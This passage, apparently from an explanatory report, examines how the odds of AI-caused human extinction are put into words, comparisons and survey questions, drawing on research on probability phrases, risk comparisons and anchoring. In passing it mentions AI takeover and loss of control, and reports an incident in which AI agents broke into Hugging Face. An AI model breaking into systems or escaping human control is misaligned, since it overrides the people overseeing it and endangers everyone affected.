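| probably not, 20–40% | unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, 25–35% | unlikely, below 33% |
| | | realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | |
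| chances about even, 40–60% | roughly even chance, 45–55% | | about as likely as not, 33–66% |
| probable, 63–87% | likely, 55–80% | likely, 55–75% | likely, above 66% |
| | very likely, 80–95% | highly likely, 80–90% | very likely, above 90% |
| almost certain, 87–99% | almost certain, 95–99% | almost certain, 95% to just under 100% | virtually certain, above 99% |

Hinton's 10% to 20% is "very unlikely" on the American scale and "highly unlikely" on the British one. On Kent's chart, a 10% chance of extinction would be "almost certainly not". A government analyst who shared Hinton's estimate could therefore write, within the rules, that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, and few readers would guess that the analyst agreed with him. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that "improbable" would probably sound more negative than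 the analyst intended.

Even one organization can define a word in two ways. In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the physical climate scientists used "unlikely" for anything below 33%, while the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* limited the word to 10–33%, so a 5% risk was "unlikely" in one volume but not in the other. All these scales are also coarse at the low end, where many extinction estimates lie. The IPCC's lowest term covers both LeCun's figure of below 0.01% and an estimate of 0.9%, which is at least ninety times higher.

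### How readers interpret the climate scale

Official definitions only help if readers know and follow them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few slightly altered, and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, a second could also open the official table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to each term.

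When the sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although "very unlikely" officially means below 10%. People also read high-probability words as too weak. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely", which officially means above 90%, below 70%. Access to the table helped only a little. Printing the ranges in the text lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, still well above the official range, and reduced the share of estimates outside their official range from 53% to 41%.

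A larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of people understood the words as the IPCC intended, and that only 40% did when the numbers appeared beside them. Budescu told the site that some participants' views about the climate might have influenced their answers. Firm opinions about AI could similarly affect how people interpret a phrase about extinction.

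The scale itself is part of the problem. Budescu describes research in which Americans explained what four of the terms meant to them in daily life, and the researchers set new boundaries to match. About 40% of answers from Australia and the United Kingdom fell in the right band under the new boundaries, compared with 26% under the official ones. Printing the numbers improves understanding by about as much.

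N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told SciDev.Net that he saw no reason to change the wording, since policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to it. But Kent's colleagues hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either, and they turned out to understand it differently when he asked each of them for a number.

People vary widely around these averages. Juanchich (2020) notes that some take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. An AI researcher who privately puts the risk of extinction at 5% and calls it "very unlikely" may therefore leave some listeners with an estimate several times higher than the researcher's own. Yet the phrase also sounds reassuring, and the probability listeners assign to it can't fully explain why.

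### The same odds, opposite conclusions

If a treatment has a 30% chance of success, a doctor could say there is "some chance" it will work, which makes the patient think of success, or that it is "doubtful", which makes the patient think of failure. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property of phrases directionality. In experiments published in 1999, they found that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", even though people assigned the two phrases similar probabilities.

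Researchers can detect the direction of a phrase, meaning whether it points towards an event happening or not happening, by asking people to finish a sentence that ends in "because". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) used this method with flood forecasts. On average, the 301 British participants took "unlikely" to mean 19% and "a small possibility" to mean 15%. Yet 91% of those who read that a flood was unlikely chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, such as the distance to the river, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility". In a second experiment, the figures were 97% and 20%, and participants again took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability.

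It is less clear whether the direction of the wording affects people's reactions. In an earlier study that Juanchich and her colleagues cite, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". In one of their own experiments, 802 people who read projections of 3°C of warming were about equally concerned whichever wording they saw, but another, with 873 people, found more concern after positive wording about rising temperatures.

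The wording had a more consistent effect on whether scientists seemed to agree. When a scientist in an imagined discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". Similarly, an AI researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 10% and calls it "unlikely" might seem to contradict Hubinger, even though their estimates are similar.

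A percentage also draws attention either to an event happening or to it not happening. In the 802-person experiment, "10–33% probability" made people think about the warming happening, much as "a small probability" did. Translating Hubinger's ">10%" into "very unlikely" would therefore shift attention to the outcome not happening, even though ODNI's rules allow that term for anything from 5% to 20%. "A small chance" would keep attention on the outcome happening. Nearly all the natural phrases for a low probability emphasize one or the other, so speakers can't avoid the choice by looking for a neutral phrase.

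### Does a worse outcome make a phrase seem more probable?

People tend to assign a higher number to the same phrase when the outcome is worse. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton examined this severity effect in 1990 using medical events. They had to account for rarity, because serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones and people tend to choose a lower number for "possible" when the event is rare. A comparison that ignores rarity can therefore understate the effect of severity.

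This may explain a contrary result in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003), which concluded that fixed definitions could lead people to underestimate the chance of severe events. Adam Harris and Adam Corner argued in 2011 that rarity explained this result, and designed scenarios in which only the severity changed. In one, a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Some participants read that it would make an island disappear, and others that high cliffs protected the island. People gave the same rise a higher probability when it would make the island disappear.

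One explanation is politeness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or doubtful?*, argue that a patient who hears "You will possibly become deaf" may suspect the doctor of softening bad news and so assume that the true probability is higher than "possibly" suggests. Doctors have more reason to be gentle about worse conditions, so this correction grows with severity. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes further studies in which listeners who thought a speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted the probability upwards, including when the speaker had used a number.

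Another explanation is that people guard against the worse mistake. Underestimating the risk of a flood can be fatal, which is much worse than wasting some sandbags, so it makes sense to err on the high side. Unlike politeness, this can also explain why the severity effect appears when people judge a probability from a picture, where nobody has softened the proportions. Politeness could still add to the effect when a person delivers the news.

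The two explanations lead to different predictions about extinction. If politeness matters most, the effect depends on how people see the speaker. Hubinger wrote bluntly about killing all humans, so readers have little reason to think he was being tactful, and a reader who thinks that AI companies exaggerate the danger for publicity would adjust the figure down. If avoiding the worse mistake matters most, extinction should produce a very strong effect, because no loss is larger, but only among people who can do something about the risk. A voter with no influence over AI development loses little by underestimating the risk, and a minister who overestimates it may block useful technology.

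Human extinction has never happened, and that rarity might lead people to interpret "possible" as a very low probability, however terrible the outcome. The experiments on severity cover illness, forensic evidence and environmental hazards, and they can't show whether severity or rarity would have more influence. A researcher could test this by describing the same AI accident as "unlikely" each time and varying whether it kills a thousand people, half of humanity or everyone. Changing the speaker from a company executive to an independent scientist would then test the politeness account.

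### Four warnings about AI without a number

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and Amodei: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement gives no probability of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could sign it, but so could someone who puts it at 0.5%, because the loss would be total. The wording made broad agreement possible, but a reader who learns only that hundreds of experts signed cannot tell how likely any of them think extinction is.

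Christiano's two warnings from the fall of 2026 are harder to interpret because they sound like estimates but use phrases that none of the official scales defines. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported under a headline about human extinction. In November, according to Forbes Australia, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

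| Wording | Event | Deadline | Probabilities the words allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "global priority" (2023 statement) | extinction | none | any that a signer thinks high enough to justify the priority |
| "non-zero chance" (Scribner) | AI kills off humanity | next decade | anything above 0% |
| "meaningful risk" (Christiano, September 2026) | irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | from 1% or less upwards |
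| "high risk" (Christiano, November 2026) | AI takeover | three years | from about 5% upwards |

The lower limits for Christiano's phrases are judgments about ordinary usage. "Meaningful" usually describes a risk large enough to affect a decision, and that threshold depends on the stakes. A precaution that costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, a risk of just over 0.1% is enough to justify the precaution. "High" is also relative. American cholesterol guidelines from 2018 class a 20% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years as high risk, while a surgeon might call a 5% chance of death during an operation high.

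When the stakes are high, a speaker can therefore reasonably call a low probability "meaningful", while the severity effect leads listeners to infer a higher one. Christiano may well have had a large number in mind, since in 2023 he put the probability of a deadly takeover at 10% to 20%. But nobody can work out his current estimate from the phrase, or tell whether it rose between September and November, because the event and the deadline changed along with the adjective.

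Scribner's "non-zero chance" has the widest range of all. Kent would have approved of it when nobody could give odds. He wanted to reserve "possible" for those cases, and he was pleased that statisticians sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability". But Hubinger had given odds, and the phrase may make his claim seem smaller, because people often use "non-zero" for a chance too low to worry about but too high to dismiss.

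Repeating a vague warning may also make a risk seem larger in a way that repeating a number doesn't. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) discusses an experiment by Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig in which two advisers each gave a stock a 60% to 69% chance of going up. Most people concluded that the chance was 60% to 69%. When both advisers instead called an event "likely", people tended to conclude that it was very likely. Several AI researchers warned of disaster in the same week of September 2026. If the result applies to these warnings, hearing several colleagues each describe a "meaningful risk" would have left readers more alarmed than any one of them intended, whereas readers given several 10% estimates would have stayed near 10%.

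### Do words avoid false precision?

The best argument for words is that nobody has the data to justify a precise number. The UK government says it uses terms such as "likely" instead of "55%" because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a number might make readers think they are more exact than they are. Extinction estimates have even less data behind them. Words also let experts publish a shared conclusion without first agreeing on a figure, which is partly why the IPCC chose them.

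Yet readers can disagree about a word far more than the experts did. A quarter of Budescu and his colleagues' volunteers thought that scientists who called a warming trend "very likely" meant a probability below 70%. Budescu and his colleagues point out that the scientists can hardly have meant that. A range such as "5% to 20%" expresses uncertainty just as openly as a word and also shows how much there is. In the 2009 experiment, volunteers who saw narrower ranges next to the words gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers do notice how precise a speaker claims to be.

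Speakers can also state the probability separately from the quality of the evidence behind it. Both governments have their analysts do this with confidence ratings, and ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers might confuse them. People who hear "about 10%, with low confidence" know that the estimate could easily change. If they hear only "unlikely", they can't tell a well-supported 30% from a guess.

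Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, report that most people have long preferred to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. They favor using numbers, noting that words work especially badly for probabilities below 10%, which people tend to interpret as much higher. However, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the reverse. Someone who calls extinction a "meaningful risk" may mainly want people to act, and the phrase can achieve that even if every listener imagines a different number.

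A forecast's wording can also affect the forecaster's credibility. *When unlikely outcomes occur* reports that forecasters lose the least credibility after an "unlikely" event happens if they gave a number. Collins and Mandel also found that, after a low-probability forecast, forecasters who had used numbers seemed more credible if the event happened, but those who had used words seemed more credible if it didn't. People can judge a forecast of extinction only if extinction hasn't happened. If the finding about words applies to AI, a researcher who called extinction "unlikely" in 2026 will therefore look better to them than one who said "10%", even if both meant the same thing.

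## What do comparisons with plane crashes and Russian roulette convey?

Readers have to guess what probability a phrase such as "meaningful risk" refers to. Comparisons give them something to picture, and speakers use them for different purposes. "Like one turn at Russian roulette" gives a sense of how large a probability is, "alongside pandemics and nuclear war" ranks one danger with others, and "arms race" describes what is happening and suggests what to do about it. One comparison can serve several purposes. Asking whether you would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing describes the size of a risk and also hints that you should refuse it.

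Most of the research concerns chemical plants, asbestos and crime. Speakers in the industrial studies usually want to reassure people, while most comparisons about AI are meant to alarm them, so the results apply only loosely to AI.

### Getting a feel for a small number

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical facility and tested whether they could tell which plants were safer. People needed fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. Describing other dangers of known probability, such as fatal car accidents, helped because it evoked people's own feelings about risk.

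Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability. In one of Hsee's experiments, people who saw only one second-hand dictionary offered more if it was intact and had 10,000 entries than if it had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both preferred the larger one. Without a second dictionary, people couldn't easily tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot. A risk of one in a million is similarly hard to judge on its own.

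Most extinction estimates are higher than LeCun's, which is below 0.01%. People have some experience of a 10% chance from weather forecasts and games, so a comparison adds less there than it would for LeCun's estimate. His figure is lower than the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN at the first attempt, while Hubinger's 10% is the chance of guessing a single digit. These comparisons match the size of the chance but don't convey the stakes.

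More dramatic comparisons may make it harder to grasp how large a probability is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that when an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on it and neglect its probability, even when the chances differ by a factor of twenty. Extinction estimates of 1% and 20% also differ by a factor of twenty, and they may feel much the same to a reader who is picturing a falling plane.

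### Peanut butter and asbestos

The best-known advice on risk comparisons comes from a manual for chemical plant managers, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*. Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) sorted comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The top rank included comparisons with an official standard and with other people's estimates of the same risk. Comparisons between unrelated risks came last. The classic mistake was to tell residents at a public meeting that a plant's emissions were less dangerous than their drive to the meeting. Unlike the emissions, driving is familiar and voluntary, and the driver has some control. Residents might also take the comparison as an insulting argument that people who drive have given up their right to object to the plant.

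By this ranking, a journalist should compare Hubinger's estimate with those of other researchers, not with plane crashes or Russian roulette. But the ranking came from experience, and Sandman later described some of the manual's conclusions as "seat-of-the-pants". In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's examples. Their ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking on any of seven measures of acceptability.

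Critics suspected the scenario had been too calm because it involved a distant town and a manager who was a friend. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, therefore repeated the study with over 200 New Jersey residents and added a version with an angry town and an unfamiliar manager. The ranking failed again in both versions, and people differed so much that no single ranking could have described them. So there is little reason to think audiences will resent a comparison simply because the two risks are unrelated.

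Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, tested whether a comparison changes how large a risk seems. They had 117 people act as jurors in a case about asbestos in a school. All of them read that three years at the school added a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. Some also saw a table in which eating peanut butter every day carried a risk of 11 in a million, along with testimony from an expert who said he would happily send his own family to the school. Another group read all of this and then a rebuttal from an opposing expert.

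| What the jurors read | Mean risk rating (of 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 3.53 | 54% |
| The risk, the table and the company's expert | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of that and the rebuttal | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison worked well, but its effect vanished once someone challenged it. The rebuttal questioned the asbestos figure, but mainly argued that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, because the benefits and alternatives may differ. By the same reasoning, someone who would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing isn't committed to opposing AI at the same odds.

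The effect may not be reliable even without a rebuttal. In Johnson (2004), *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, 303 New Jersey residents rated comparisons favorably, but reading them did not significantly lower their estimates of the factory's risk. An expert told the mock jurors what to conclude, which may account for some of the difference.

### Beasts, viruses and arms races

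A metaphor can also suggest a remedy. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Both versions had the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. People who read the beast version were somewhat under 20 percentage points more likely to propose police and prisons, while those who read the virus version leaned more towards social reform.

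*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four follow-up experiments that added a version with no metaphor and found no effect of the metaphor. Two of them also recorded people's preferences before they read the report. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they saw. In reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reports new experiments in which the metaphors still affected people's preferences, though public opinion on crime had shifted since the original work. Christmann and Göhring (2016) reproduced the main effect in German. The effect is probably real under some conditions, but it is too fragile to support confident predictions about other topics.

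The closest test for AI is an American survey experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. All participants first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead. Others read a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, accompanied by either a quotation from Elon Musk or an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. None of the messages changed support for cooperation with China much. Because everyone had read the words "arms race", we can't tell from the experiment what effect the metaphor itself has.

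More recent experiments also don't isolate the effect of an analogy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the views of 815 Americans before and after they read about AI. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. A separate set of articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called "Doomsday", changed views substantially. One passage compared the power of future AI to that of nuclear weapons, but readers also saw several pages of other warnings, any of which could have caused the change.

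*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment with 42 people. Participants who first imagined deciding whether to launch a military strike in a crisis over AI gave a 48% chance that the United States and China would agree not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, compared with 39% among the other participants. The result is weak because the sample was so small, and it concerns what people expect governments to do rather than what they want them to do.

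A real case may persuade people who dismiss hypothetical ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In July, warnings from Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't convince conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these with the story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found the new script much more persuasive. Participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* without being asked for examples. But the new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and different people heard each version, so the incident may not fully explain the difference.

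Researchers still do not seem to have randomly assigned people to read the same extinction estimate with a plane-crash comparison, a Russian roulette comparison or no comparison, and then asked them which policies they support. Until someone does, the AI comparisons have to be judged mainly on their accuracy.

### One bullet, six chambers

The table sets out what each of the common comparisons implies.

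| Comparison | Size of the chance | Who is at risk | Who chose the risk | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian roulette | always 16.7% | the player | the player | a game with no benefit |
| A plane with a 10% chance of crashing | same as the estimate | everyone on board | each passenger | the safe option of staying home |
| "Alongside pandemics and nuclear war" | not stated | whole populations | hardly anyone at risk | a claim to public attention |
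| Nuclear weapons | not stated | whole populations | governments | treaties, inspections, deterrence |
| Arms race | not stated | the country that loses | competing governments | a rival who will not stop |

A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 1 in 6 (16.7%) chance of firing. That is within Hinton's range of 10% to 20%, but it is 1.7 times a 10% estimate and 3.3 times a 5% estimate, which would correspond to one bullet in twenty chambers. The philosopher Toby Ord used the image more carefully in *The Precipice* (2020), applying it to his estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe from all causes this century. He put the chance from AI alone at 1 in 10, so a writer who cites Ord when applying the image to AI overstates his estimate by two-thirds.

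People also play Russian roulette in rounds. If the player spins the cylinder before each turn, the chance of dying within four turns is 1 − (5/6)^4, or about 52%. A writer who uses the comparison should therefore say whether the estimate corresponds to one turn or the whole game.

The game also differs from AI development in who takes the risk and why. The player risks only their own life, whereas an AI company that causes extinction kills people who never agreed to take part. Speakers often fix this by imagining that the company points the gun at everyone else. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" also conveys the lack of consent, without implying a particular probability. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) quotes it just before Hubinger's estimate. Neither image conveys the possible benefits of AI. Nobody gains much from surviving Russian roulette, but many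 people expect AI to bring new medicines and greater wealth. Someone who accepts the comparison therefore accepts, perhaps without noticing, that there are no benefits to weigh against the risk.

### Would you board the plane?

Campaigners used the plane comparison in 2023 to publicise a survey of AI researchers, and it is still in use. *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) places that question directly above Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. The question's 10% matches the lower end of his range, and readers can see from the comparison that 10% is enormous by the standards of flying.

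The headline leaves out how much higher a 10% chance of crashing is than the actual risk of flying. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in every 5.8 million. A 10% chance is roughly 580,000 times as high. At that rate, about 11,000 of 2024's flights would have crashed every day.

But setting this count of accidents beside Hinton's estimate can make the estimate look like another measurement. A closer comparison would be a new type of aircraft that has never flown, where one engineer puts the chance of a crash at 10% and another puts it below 0.01%. Supporters of the comparison consider it fair because many people would still refuse to board. Those people would be refusing because the plane is untested and its engineers disagree, though, not because anyone had established that one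 such plane in ten crashes.

Asking readers whether they would board the plane also implies that they could opt out of the risk. A nervous passenger can take the train, but refusing to use AI would not protect anyone from human extinction caused by AI. The closer analogy is asking whether a regulator should let the plane take off with the whole population on board, which is a question about law.

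### Nuclear war as a ranking and as a model

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement places extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war as a priority but gives no probability. The signatories didn't claim that AI is as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war is to break out, though a reader could infer this from the comparison.

The ranking may have surprised much of the public. GovAI's *Appendix C*, from the same 2019 report, lists Americans' average ratings of 15 global risks. Harmful consequences of AI tied for the lowest likelihood, at 45%, and their impact was rated 2.29, compared with 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction. These ratings are old and don't refer to extinction. More recently, the Jamestown Foundation reported on Chinese students who placed misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Putting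 AI next to nuclear war contradicts the ranking that audiences like these already hold, and it is unknown whether one sentence can change it.

Comparing AI with nuclear *weapons* is a stronger claim because it suggests a set of policies. Newport took Hubinger's estimate to mean that Anthropic's employees believe they are building a weapon of mass destruction. If so, the obvious response is the one governments developed for nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template for AI arms control. That is a reasonable starting point for military systems, the paper's subject, but it fits less well with the extinction scenario that worries Hubinger, in which an AI system acts against everyone's wishes, including its owner's. Deterrence works by threatening a government that wants to survive, and in this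 scenario no government controls the system. Inspection would also be harder than it is for enriched uranium, because anyone with suitable computers can copy a model's files.

Matthew Barnett argues in *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024) that speakers choose such comparisons for the image they evoke and end up giving listeners a detailed but false picture of how AI will behave. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a systematic review of the academic literature, partly defends analogies, finding that researchers often use the nuclear analogy in ways that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. One such use is to open ambitious proposals to discussion by pointing out that governments have already negotiated limits on a technology they considered vital to their security. This defense supports arguments about what governments can do, but not any particular probability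 of extinction.

### A race with one rival or two

The arms-race comparison is unusual because people use it mainly to argue against restrictions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers cite a race with China to resist new rules, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that the way to win is to "outrace them in innovation". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the idea of a race to the Biden administration's effort to slow China by restricting its access to chips. So people can use the comparison to justify strict rules for a rival's industry and light ones at home. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that talk of a race is increasing mistrust in both countries.

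Calling the development of superintelligence a "race" obscures the possibility that the winner dies along with the loser. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first if it is careful and a 70% chance if it hurries, and that hurrying raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 20%, whoever gets there first. Hurrying increases the country's chance of coming first and surviving from 47.5% to 56%, but it also quadruples the chance that everyone dies. A leader who thinks only about the rival overlooks the added risk of extinction. Whether to hurry depends on how much worse extinction is than coming second.

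*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that cooperation could reduce both the technical danger and the risk that an opponent gains a decisive advantage, so leading countries would have reason to cooperate once they understood the risks. This argument may be too optimistic about verification, but it challenges the assumption that the other side can't be persuaded to slow down.

Public support for US leadership in AI is compatible with support for strict rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for keeping an edge over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States could lose its lead as a result. Unlike a slogan about winning the race, this survey made people choose between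 the two.

### Is the safety record of other industries the right yardstick?

People who compare AI with aviation or nuclear power often argue that societies have already decided, after long experience, how much risk to accept from dangerous technologies, and could hold AI to a similar standard. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made this case for years, often using nuclear plants as his example.

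Regulators in the United States and Europe expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance of extinction is about 1.2 in a million per hour, roughly 1,200 times that limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.1% over a decade, which is a hundredth of Hubinger's threshold. Many such accidents would kill nobody outside the plant. Defenders say the limit for AI should be stricter than either of these because extinction is far worse than either accident.

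The main objection is that these limits rest on data. Aircraft makers test parts until they break, and investigators study every serious crash. The first item on the checklist for communicators in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (Sandman, 1993) is whether they are sure of the data about both risks. They can't be sure of it for AI extinction. If the true risk were 0.001%, a comparison based on 10% would overstate the risk by a factor of ten thousand.

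Defenders can reply that nuclear engineers also used models to calculate the chance of a meltdown before they had seen many. Experience has been worse than the benchmark. Five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. But the engineers could use the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has equivalent data for an AI system that doesn't yet exist.

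The better reply is that the developer should have to provide the evidence. Aviation authorities require a manufacturer to show that a new aircraft is safe, and they don't approve it if the data are missing. On this view, the lack of data about AI is a reason to withhold permission, and it matters little whether Hubinger's figure should have been 10% or 1%. But no AI company can currently show that the risk of extinction is as low as one in a million, let alone one in a billion, so applying the rule to superintelligence would ban it until someone invents a way to meet the standard. Some defenders want such a ban, but others would have to explain what weaker proof they would accept, and they can't get the answer from the comparison with aircraft.

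## How much do estimates depend on how the question is asked?

An estimate such as a 10% risk of extinction depends partly on how the question was asked. The person asking chooses the answer format, the time frame and sometimes a few examples, and these choices can matter far more than how a speaker or journalist later presents the number. When the organizers of one survey changed their question, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

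Most of the evidence on this point comes from surveys about AI itself, so there is less need to extrapolate from research on medicine or floods. Its main weakness is that researchers often changed several things at once.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT in 2022, also put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Most lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's two main groups, which the institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Superforecasters, who have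 a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, gave 1% for extinction from any cause and 0.38% for AI. The experts gave 6% and 3%.

The institute then asked the same sample a different question. It first showed people the known odds of ten events, including a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

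| Risk by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" after the examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

At least half of those who answered the second question considered extinction by AI less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

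The two median answers about AI differ by a factor of 600,000, so they can't both be nearly right. If there is a correct probability, at least one of them misses it by a factor of 775 or more (the square root of 600,000). The blogger titotal reaches the same conclusion in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* and takes the result as a sign that anchoring effects could be enormous in this field.

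The ratio between the two risks hardly changed, however. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other dangers but not of how large any of them is. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found a similar pattern in the prices people offer for goods. They had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price. Students with high digits then offered much more for wine and computer accessories than students with low digits did, but nearly all the students offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

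The medians also don't show how far each person moved. A median of 5% means that at least half of the sample answered 5% or more, and a median of 1 in 15 million means that at least half answered that or less. If each group was barely more than half of the sample, as few as a handful of people could have been in both. The others could have started lower, at 1% for example, or hardly changed their answers. Only a comparison of each person's two answers would show how far they moved.

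### Format and examples changed together

People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, less than a twofold difference.

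An estimate of a percentage of countries must fall between 0 and 100, and most people know that the answer isn't near either extreme. Estimates of a small probability can vary by a much larger factor. As titotal points out, someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population can still rule out 20 billion because no country is that large, but no comparable fact stops them from making a probability estimate ten thousand times smaller.

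The ten examples were one possible anchor, since several were very rare events. The "1 in X" format may have been another, because people see it with a large X mostly in connection with lotteries and freak accidents, so the blank may suggest a large number. Everyday percentages, such as the chance of rain or of an election win, are nearly always between 1% and 99%, and 0.000003% is awkward to write. The percentage question may therefore have raised people's estimates as much as the second question lowered them.

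Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave an example of this upward pull in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. As he recalled it, a New York Times journalist had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI causes human extinction. She said she was an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%, which looks low on a scale from 0 to 100.

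The 1-in-X format also makes a risk seem slightly larger, so people need a larger X to express a tiny risk. This effect could explain only a very small part of a 600,000-fold drop in estimates.

The survey can't separate these influences, because the people who saw the examples were also the ones who filled in "1 in X". Of the four possible combinations, the institute tried two:

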